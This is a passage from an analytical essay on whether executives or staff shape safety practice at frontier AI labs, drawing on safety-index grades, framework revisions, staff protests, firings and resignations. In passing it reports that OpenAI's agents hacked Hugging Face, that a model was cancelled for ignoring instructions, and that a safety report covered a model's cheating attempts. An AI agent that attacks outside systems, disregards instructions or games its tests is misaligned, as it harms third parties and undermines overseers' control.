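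Meta's score barely moved at first, from 1.06 to 1.10, then rose to 1.32 by July 2026. The reviewers credited Meta with more testing and a more detailed framework, and noticed a change of attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after the leadership reshuffle. So most of the improvement followed the change of leadership by about half a year. This roughly fits Andrew Hopkins's argument about structure, since a new leader needs time to change procedures.

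But some of Meta's safety work came before Wang. Meta published its first framework four months before he arrived. In 2026, reviewers praised its threat modelling (working out step by step how someone could use a model to cause a disaster), but Meta had already scored highest of the twelve companies on this in the framework study.

Other labs improved too. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Meta gained 0.26 points, Z.ai 0.26, Google DeepMind 0.25, OpenAI 0.18, DeepSeek 0.10 and Anthropic 0.02, while xAI lost 0.58. Google DeepMind gained almost as much as Meta without changing its chief executive.

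Economists would handle this by subtracting the average change at the other labs, a method called difference-in-differences. Without xAI, the other five labs gained 0.16 on average, and Meta gained 0.10 more than that. Including xAI, which had a bad year, lowers the average gain to 0.04 and raises Meta's lead to 0.22, more than doubling the apparent effect of Meta's new leadership.

We couldn't tell from even the larger figure who was responsible. Wang and the recruits arrived at about the same time, as if Alder and Birch had swapped both leaders and staff on the same night. The recruits might have brought testing habits from their old labs, or Wang might have demanded more testing. Because Zuckerberg stayed in charge, we could equally describe Meta as a lab that improved under the same leader when its staff changed. But he chose the new AI chief and approved the spending on recruits, so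 he probably deserves part of the credit whichever explanation is right.

The law may also explain Meta's fuller framework. According to the institute, Meta, xAI and the three leading labs all updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta might therefore have written a fuller framework whoever ran its AI work.

Not all the changes were improvements. The reviewers said Meta had weakened its commitment to pause development. They also faulted it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company, and for suppressing dissent in other cases.

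#### xAI: the same leader, falling grades

xAI changed in the opposite direction with the same person in charge. In February 2025 it published a draft framework with specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July it released its Grok 4 model without the safety report it had promised. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the limits in the draft. In August xAI published the final framework, and the limits were gone.

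Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found that xAI had also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. The draft committed xAI to telling law enforcement about certain dangers "immediately", but the final version said only that it "may" do so. xAI gave no clear reason for the changes. The timing looks bad because xAI removed the limits a month after a model had exceeded them, although a company can legitimately revise a draft.

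Musk's fixed traits can't explain why xAI became worse, because they were the same before it did. His decisions could explain it, and so could the loss of colleagues who might have argued with him. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, most of them after the release of Grok 4. But the company was already breaking its promises before most of these departures, which weakens the case that they caused the decline.

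A lawsuit may show some of what happened inside xAI. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). According to Dmytro Sizov's account of the complaint for InternetUA (2026), Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI wasn't prioritizing safety while building Grok. He was worried that the chatbot might encourage discrimination and help people learn about weapons of mass destruction.

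If Kim is right, at least one xAI employee wanted to be more careful and his managers stopped him, which would favour the top-down claim. But these are allegations from someone with a stake in the dispute. They also contrast with the August framework, which promised to protect whistleblowers and so scored 75% in the framework study for encouraging staff to speak up.

The latest departures came too late to affect the grades. In November 2026 Musk's AI group laid off about 60 people, including most of the team that made its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The layoffs may not make safety testing worse, and it is rarely possible to tell from headcounts alone whether the people who left did safety work.

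That matters because safety teams are small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A lab that lost ten particular people could have nobody left who knew how to run its tests, whereas it could replace a thousand other engineers with little effect on those tests. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

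xAI's fall in the index also owes something to silence. It ignored the institute's survey for the first time since the index began. Its biggest drops were a full letter in governance (D to F) and a full letter in information sharing (C to D). Since each area counts for a sixth of the total, those two changes are worth about 0.33 of the 0.52 points it lost after December. The letters are rounded, so this is approximate, but much of the fall came in areas where telling outsiders less can lower a company's grade.

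xAI's grade for current harms couldn't fall any further. Reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to create fake nude pictures of real people, including minors. xAI had already received an F in this area in December.

#### Google DeepMind: two years of policy changes before the leader changed

A lab's policy can change several times under the same leader. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, all published while Hassabis was chief executive.

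The September 2025 version both added and removed safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the framework now covered models with a dangerous ability to manipulate people, and extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally. A model that can greatly speed up AI research can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

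Stelling and colleagues compared this version with the previous one and found that some details had been removed. The earlier version named three councils that oversaw safety decisions, while the new one referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also set a rough numerical warning level for AI that speeds up AI research, such as doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new one kept the warning level but dropped the number. It also let the company justify a release by arguing that the model would add little to the risk from competitors' models.

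The April 2026 update to Google DeepMind's framework moved back towards caution. It introduced "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches the most dangerous levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary, it also raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

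Hassabis was in charge throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the changes. They might have come from him changing his mind, from something safety staff had learned, from Google's lawyers or from what rivals were doing. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations are right.

Hassabis's departure as CEO is an imperfect test of the top-down claim because it was gradual and incomplete. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the announcement on 5 August formalised a shift away from daily management that was already under way. Hassabis also became chairman of the unit, and his successor, Kavukcuoglu, was an insider who had been its chief technology officer. The lab was also losing senior researchers, and its next flagship model was months late, a delay that puts pressure on any leader to shorten testing.

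The index's evidence ends two months before the announcement, so its latest grades describe the lab under Hassabis. The first substantial evidence from after the announcement is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. It covers tests by outside experts, the model's attempts to cheat, and the risk that people might lose control of it. It also assesses the model against the tracked capability levels introduced in April, before Kavukcuoglu took over.

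Some of the people also stayed. Anca Dragan, who helped announce the September 2025 framework, also co-wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the public summary of the new model's safety work. Two months after the change of leader, the lab was still using the previous leader's rules, and at least one of the same senior safety people was explaining them. A later comparison might reveal more, but it would also have to account for the departures of Dean, Shazeer and Jumper.

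### How easily could this happen by chance?

In December 2025, the labs in fourth to eighth place on the index (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) were only 0.19 points apart, so Meta's climb and xAI's fall are less impressive than they sound. Meta would have reached fourth place even if its score had stayed at 1.10, ahead of Z.ai, whose score dropped to 0.88.

Suppose these five labs were equally safe and small differences in grading put them in a random order each time. They could finish in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. How many would include moves as large as a rise of two places and a fall of three?

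A lab falls at least three places only if December's fourth-placed lab finishes seventh or eighth, or the fifth-placed lab finishes eighth, which happens in 66 of the 120 orders. In all but three of those, another lab rises at least two places. Chance alone would therefore produce a pair of moves at least as large as the ones people noticed 53% of the time, in 63 of the 120 orders.

Anyone who had predicted that Meta would rise and xAI would fall would have a stronger argument. Meta would have to finish fourth and xAI seventh or eighth, with the other three labs in any order. That describes 12 of the 120 possible orders (1 × 2 × 6), or one in ten, which is still too weak a result to support a theory of corporate power.

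The scores contain more information than the ranks, and xAI's score fell by 0.52 points, much more than the gaps between the labs. But DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points in the second half of 2025 and then fell by 0.55. If a score can rise and fall that much within a year, a half-point fall isn't clear proof that safety practice collapsed. I trust the specific evidence about xAI's missing report and rewritten framework more than its score.

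Changes in the grading could also change a lab's score. The December 2025 panel had eight reviewers and 35 indicators, while the July 2026 panel had seven reviewers, one of them new, and 37 indicators. If all seven graded every area and the new reviewer marked Meta one full letter lower than the person he replaced, Meta's overall score would fall by a seventh of a point (0.14), more than half of its gain since December.

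### What the grades reward

The institute's experts can grade labs only on what they can find out, so a lab that stops telling anyone about its tests may get the same low mark as one that stops testing. The institute acknowledges that it can't check most of what companies report, and that its approach may undervalue safety culture because outsiders can't easily observe it.

Suppose Alder finishes its tests before 90% of its releases but publishes nothing, while Birch finishes them before 50% and publishes everything. Birch could well get the better grade. If Alder then hired a chief executive who liked publicity, its grade would rise sharply even if it did no more testing than before.

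The index also partly grades leaders directly. Companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and leaders' behaviour counts towards another, on whether staff can safely report concerns. If labs with outspoken leaders get higher scores, part of that relationship comes from the scoring. A fair test would have to remove these indicators and check whether the remaining scores still varied with differences between leaders.

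The institute is also trying to change what these companies do. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that they were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index gives labs credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Grading every lab harshly would do little to distort a comparison between them, because it would lower all the scores together. Giving credit for agreeing with the institute is a bigger problem, because some labs' leaders are much closer to its views than others.

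### The differences that didn't move

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished first, second and third in all three editions of the index, and Anthropic's score never moved by more than 0.03 points. In July 2026 Anthropic was two points ahead of xAI, and no lab's score changed by nearly that much over the year.

Anthropic's lead hardly changes, so studying changes inside labs can't explain it. The lead could come from Dario Amodei, the company's only chief executive so far, from the cautious people who joined early, or from its unusual form of ownership. All three were there from the start.

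A lab's safety policy can change in important ways while its score stays steady. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and explained its reasons at length. One of the index's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, presumably because the rest of the framework was more detailed than its rivals'.

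OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. The top-down claim is about differences between labs, so it does little to explain why four companies with different leaders made similar changes. Those leaders may have thought alike, but outside pressure on all four would produce the same pattern.

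## When have staff changed what a lab did?

Staff at AI companies have organised against their employers' decisions several times since 2018, and some of those decisions then changed. This doesn't prove that staff caused the changes, because leaders may already have wanted to drop an unpopular plan. Judging each case requires knowing what staff asked for, what they could threaten to do, what changed, and whether leaders had other reasons to make the change.

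### Project Maven, 2018

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense use AI to analyse drone footage through Project Maven. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. The others could mainly threaten to embarrass Google and make it harder for the company to recruit.

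In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles for its AI work that ruled out weapons. Google gave up little money, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million and the company's annual revenue was more than $100 billion. But executives had hoped the contract would lead to much larger military ones and had spent weeks defending it, so they would probably have renewed it if nobody had protested.

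Staff won less than it seemed at the time. The military continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. Google also resisted when more money was at stake. In 2024 employees protested against Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 of them, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract.

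### The letter that brought Altman back

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Jakub Pachocki and two other senior researchers resigned that night (Victor and Efrati, *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*). By Monday, more than 700 of the company's 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman (AllSides, *OpenAI in ‘intense discussions’ to prevent staff exodus*, 2023).

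This was a much stronger threat than the one Google faced. Over 90% of the staff had signed, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, was ready to hire them. They could leave together without losing their salaries or their access to computing power, so the board had good reason to believe them. Altman was back within days. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) credits his return to the staff's threat.

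Altman's return is the clearest case of staff reversing a major decision at a lab. The board had just fired him, so it wouldn't have brought him back without pressure. Microsoft and other investors also wanted him back, but they would have had less leverage if the staff had been content to stay under someone else.

Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive also shows that powerful staff don't necessarily make a lab more cautious. The board had a legal duty to the company's mission rather than to its investors, and staff overruled it in favour of Altman, who some former colleagues thought was commercialising AI too fast. Their support for him doesn't mean they were indifferent to safety. Aleksander Madry, one of the three researchers who resigned the day the board fired Altman, led a team that evaluated risks from AI. Staff may also have thought that moving the whole company into Microsoft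 would be worse for safety than having Altman back.

Some had other reasons to sign. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Being one of the few who didn't sign would also be awkward, since all their colleagues could read the list. In an online discussion, *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter compared the letter to a document that people in communist Czechoslovakia signed for fear of losing their jobs. The comparison is a stretch, but some of the 700 people who signed may not have had strong views about the board.

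The episode complicates the claim that leaders set safety practice from the top down. Altman has controlled OpenAI's budgets and launches since then because staff insisted that he return. Pachocki became chief scientist the next year. If Altman and Pachocki now set the lab's safety practice, they do so partly because of what staff did in 2023.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares. Within about a week, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it wouldn't take anyone's earned shares.

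A few former employees wanted to speak freely and keep their shares, and a journalist helped them. There was no mass letter this time, but current staff held shares on the same terms, so nearly everyone at the company had a personal reason to object. Leaders also had reasons to back down quickly, because the terms looked terrible and they had little to lose by dropping them. Staff probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

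The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all the leading labs to give up such agreements and protect people who raise concerns. Not every lab has done so, and the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta over this in 2026.

Although the reversal didn't make anyone test a model more carefully, it helps safety by giving outsiders a better chance of learning when a lab is careless. For the same reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protections for whistleblowers.

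### A petition that leaders signed too

The largest staff action of 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. News reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. The petition had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. Fortune later reported more than 1,300, which is consistent with the "more than 1,000" that Curi gave in Axios.

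The signatories didn't ask their own employers to do anything, and they made no threats. They said that each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

This was also not clearly a case of staff against leaders. Ten of the first 20 signatories listed on the petition's website had titles such as co-founder, chief executive or chief scientist. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues. So the idea may have started with staff, but leaders had adopted it before most people heard of it.

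Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to concern among their staff. If so, employees influenced the use of computing power and the timing of new models, which would be far more important than the companies' endorsements.

It is doubtful that staff changed what OpenAI did. The company began restricting its research right after the Hugging Face attack, before the petition appeared, and later paused work on Astra because of test results. Staff concern may have made both decisions easier or affected how long the restrictions lasted, but the leaders had a very good reason to stop even without it.

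In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the petition, calling on the labs to agree among themselves on how to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, had already written beside his signature on the petition that he would like the labs to start designing such arrangements voluntarily.

### OpenAI's politics

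Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some employees saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

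His message is good evidence that staff mattered, because he said he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had also given employees a preview of a company blog post. Executives don't usually show staff a post in advance unless they care how staff will react.

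But Brockman had other reasons to stop. The second donation was due in the first quarter and hadn't arrived by then. In May he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The public had also turned against AI and data centres, so his association with the group was becoming a liability for OpenAI (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

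A group of OpenAI employees later pooled more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group that attributed Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company. The employees announced the donation in July, so it can't have caused his reversal, which he had told them about in June. Their donation was also less than 1% of what he withheld, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

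Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to working with lawmakers. Curi reports that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". Sources close to the labs gave Curi a more cynical explanation, that executives expected some regulation whatever they did and wanted to help write it.

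OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out staff influence. Researchers see the most of what the technology can do, so if their findings changed the leaders' minds, they had influence through information rather than threats. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that counts as real authority. But the technology can't be the whole explanation, because labs with similarly capable models have taken different positions. Anthropic endorsed California's main AI safety bill in September 2025, for example, and OpenAI did not.

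### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Department of Defense because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Curi writes that researchers then complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal. She doesn't say which terms they objected to, but the implied threat is clear enough, since a company that needs its top scientists can't easily sign a deal they find unacceptable.

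Amodei had publicly defended the same two limits, so the staff may have been holding their chief executive to a position he already held. Their pressure could still have strengthened his position in the negotiation, because a leader who can truthfully say that his researchers would revolt if he gave in may lead the other side to ask for less.

### Cheap concessions and expensive ones

A simple calculation helps to explain why some demands succeed and others don't. Let p be the chance, as leaders see it, that staff will carry out a threat. Let L be what the company would lose if they did, and C the cost of giving them what they want. Leaders who care only about money should concede when

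p × L > C

Suppose 20 researchers at Alder, one of the invented labs, threaten to leave. Losing them would cost Alder $500 million, and its leaders think there is a 10% chance the researchers mean it, so the expected loss is $50 million. Alder should give up a $9 million contract or a $25 million donation to keep them, but it shouldn't delay a launch if the delay would cost $300 million, unless it thinks the chance of their leaving is above 60%.

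Leaders tend to give in to staff when they would lose more by refusing. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, but kept its far larger contract with Israel. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, staff were almost certain to leave unless he returned, and the board stood to lose nearly the whole company, so it took him back despite strongly opposing his return. Leaders also care about more than money, and some will delay a launch because they agree with the staff asking for the delay.

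If the calculation is roughly right, staff should find it easier to change a lab's public positions and contracts than its testing, computing power or release dates. The next table sorts the cases by layer of safety practice.

| Layer | What changed | Staff's probable influence |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Google's 2018 ban on AI weapons | Large, but the ban lasted less than seven years |
| Money and computing power | No clear case | Indirect, through Altman's return |
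| Training and release decisions | Pauses in training in 2026 | Uncertain, since the security incidents were reason enough |
| Everyday testing and monitoring | OpenAI's promise of lasting access for outside evaluators | Some, mostly through safety staff's normal work |
| None of these | Maven contract, exit agreements, political donation, support for state bills | Ranges from modest to large |

Most of the clear successes are in the bottom row. One of them, the restoration of Altman, was much bigger than the rest because staff chose the person who would make decisions about everything else. That choice may have been their largest effect on safety practice, but nobody can say whether it made OpenAI safer.

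The best counterexample is OpenAI's promise to outside evaluators. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and on 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Safety staff had worked closely with METR and wanted the arrangement to continue. If OpenAI keeps the promise, it will affect everyday testing. But OpenAI's leaders also had their own reason to make it, because the company badly needed somebody credible to vouch for it after the attack.

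Staff may also change a release by doing their ordinary jobs. In September OpenAI cancelled its Astra 6.1 model because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). There is no sign that anyone threatened to quit over it. But someone had to test the model and report that it wasn't good enough, and that person may have affected a release date more than 1,300 signatories did.

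That points to a bias in the whole comparison. Newspapers report cancelled contracts, but they rarely hear that an engineer persuaded a team lead to spend another week on testing. Suppose staff win 20 changes to contracts and public positions and 20 changes to testing, and outsiders learn of half of the first kind and a twentieth of the second. The public record will then contain ten changes to contracts and positions and only one to testing. The evidence does suggest that organised protest has mostly changed things outside safety practice, but we can infer much less from it about staff's day-to-day influence.

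### Where the leverage comes from

Researchers have bargaining power mainly because they are hard to replace, but this mostly helps those whose departure would delay the next model. Safety researchers may be just as hard to replace, but losing them matters less to a company in a hurry. The staff with the strongest reasons to ask for caution may therefore have the least power to insist on it, unless colleagues who build the models support them.

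Shares can strengthen or weaken a researcher's position. Someone who has already sold $10 million worth can afford to resign on principle, while someone who expects to become rich when the company goes public has a reason to stay quiet until then and to dislike anything that might lower the price. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had a large financial stake in Altman's return, and until 2024 the company could use former employees' shares to discourage them from criticizing it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public, so many researchers now have more to lose from a safety scandal, including one they might start by speaking out.

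The other source is researchers' unusual freedom to speak. Curi notes that the labs have largely let them criticise rivals and discuss the dangers of AI on the social network X. A public post takes little effort and can reach journalists, lawmakers and possible recruits within an hour, so it raises L without anyone resigning. This works only while the company tolerates it, and in October 2026 some OpenAI staff began to wonder how long the company would.

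### The dismissals of October 2026

On 11 September, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that it let him say so. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI had fired him, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it.

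OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the details.

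The three replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information and said they had followed the company's rules as they stood at the time. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job.
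- Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. It had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

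Reports of OpenAI's position on METR don't quite agree. The Straits Times reported that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had not linked the firings to communication with METR.

All three were outspoken safety staff, which looks suspicious but has an innocent explanation. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators handle secrets and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more chances to break a rule about information. Also, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition, according to Korbak and colleagues, and there is no sign that the company fired them for it. On the other hand, a company that wanted to get rid of critics would probably look for a breach of the rules, and would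 find one easily if the rules were still changing. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way.

The dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI had good grounds. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them. The three say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though they have an interest in saying so. OpenAI could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing clear rules for working with outsiders, which was one of their requests.

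OpenAI had done something similar in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped to remove Altman. Leaders can also weaken a group without firing anyone. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly split up its preparedness team and moved the work into other groups, which Brockman said would bring safety and model development closer together (CTech). He may be right, but the specialists will find it harder to act together now that they work in separate groups.

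### Will the leverage last?

Automation may weaken this bargaining power, as some researchers told Axios they feared. In the Alder example, suppose agents learn to do most of what the 20 researchers do, and the cost of losing them falls from $500 million to $50 million. With the same one in ten chance they leave, the expected loss is $5 million, so Alder's leaders would no longer give up even the $9 million contract.

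The decline may not be smooth. While agents still need human supervision, a few people may each oversee work that once took hundreds, and a lab that lost them could be in serious trouble. Their threats to leave would matter more than any researcher's do today. But a lab that depends on ten people can pay them enormous sums and choose them for their loyalty, whereas OpenAI's board had to deal with more than 700 employees in 2023.

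Staff who want lasting influence have a reason to turn their present leverage into rules, such as guaranteed access for outside evaluators or a right to stop unsafe work without permission. But a company can take back a rule it wrote for itself, as Google did when it abandoned its ban on weapons. That would be harder if the rule were in a contract with an outside party or in a law.

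## What do resignations show, and do they change anything?

Staff who can't win an argument with their leaders can still leave. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and that loyalty makes them slower to leave. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and after that hardly anyone complains.

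Hirschman also noticed that exit works badly when an organisation can harm everybody. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Such officials may stay to prevent something worse, and that reason feels stronger as the organisation becomes more dangerous. Researchers who fear that their lab will cause a catastrophe have the same difficulty, because quitting doesn't protect them from it.

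A resignation can show outsiders that someone on the staff lost an argument, and it changes who takes part in later ones. If a researcher leaves after losing to the chief executive, that is some evidence that leaders set safety practice. It is also evidence that the staff didn't all agree.

### The group that founded Anthropic

The most consequential exit began in December 2020, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, announced he was leaving. OpenAI said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research, and that it supported them. They started Anthropic in 2021.

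Amodei has disputed the usual explanation, which is that they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had helped commercialise GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and that the disagreement was about how to do it. He had tried what Hirschman calls voice, but had come to think it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

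People also disagree about how many of the group were safety researchers, though journalists often describe them all that way. Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, clearly was one. But Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were best known for showing how predictably models improve as they get bigger. Jack Clark worked on policy. Amodei had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016 before he oversaw GPT-3, so he could be counted either way. The count matters because a lab loses caution when safety specialists leave, but also loses skill when the builders of its best model leave, and here a new rival gained both.

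OpenAI replaced some of what it had lost. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead its work on alignment.

The effects on the rest of the industry were larger but mixed, with some working against others. Anthropic published the first safety framework of any frontier lab in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These rivals seem to have copied Anthropic, as its leaders had hoped, but some might have written a framework anyway, because the British government had also asked the labs for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

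The staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, partly for fear of starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway. The founders' departure may have improved several labs' written safety policies, but it may also have shortened everyone's development schedule.

### Jan Leike's missing computing power

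Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, a few days after Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with him. Leike said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

They had disagreed about computing power, among other things. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its supply over four years, but the New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The team lasted less than a year, so a slow start didn't strictly break the promise, but OpenAI ended any chance of catching up when it closed the team in the same month that Leike left.

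According to Tech Brew, Altman said in the same article that he was out of tune with much of traditional AI safety. Leaders rarely come so close to confirming a former employee's account of what divided them. Leike's departure supports the top-down claim fairly well as it applies to money and computing power, because he led a team, didn't get what he wanted from the people who controlled the budget, and left.

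OpenAI divided the team's work among other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment, but he too left in August, for Anthropic. That month Fortune (2024) published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in the spring. He thought about 16 people there were still working on the long-term safety of very capable AI, down from about 30. OpenAI kept about two thirds of the people it hired over the two years to mid-2025, so losing nearly half a group within months was unusually fast. But Kokotajlo was counting from outside the company, and the numbers are small.

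The change most likely to have resulted from Leike's resignation is the safety and security committee that OpenAI's board set up eleven days after he explained why he left. Altman sat on the committee at first and left it that September. But the row over OpenAI's exit agreements had broken out in the same week as Leike's departure, and either embarrassment could have prompted the board to act.

OpenAI did not put a great deal of computing power into monitoring its models until the summer of 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The hack evidently persuaded OpenAI's leaders to do so, when the resignation of their head of alignment had not.

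Leike's departure hurt OpenAI's safety effort more than it hurt his own research. Within the month he had joined Anthropic to work on much the same problem, and Schulman followed, so the field as a whole kept some of what OpenAI lost. Altman and Amodei both contributed to this sorting process, since Altman had given Leike a reason to leave and Amodei had given him somewhere to go. The two labs became less alike, though neither had changed its chief executive.

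### A closed team and a vague letter

Careful people can also lose influence without leaving. In 2024 OpenAI created a small Mission Alignment team to explain and promote the company's goal of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It closed the team in February 2026, moved the members to other jobs and gave the team's head, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, which may be true, but it left the company without a team with that job.

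Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the same week. CNN (2026) linked the departures to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic to go public, which would bring both companies growth and closer scrutiny.

The resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, drew the most attention. In a letter to colleagues, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Sharma planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the letter gave no specific reason for leaving.

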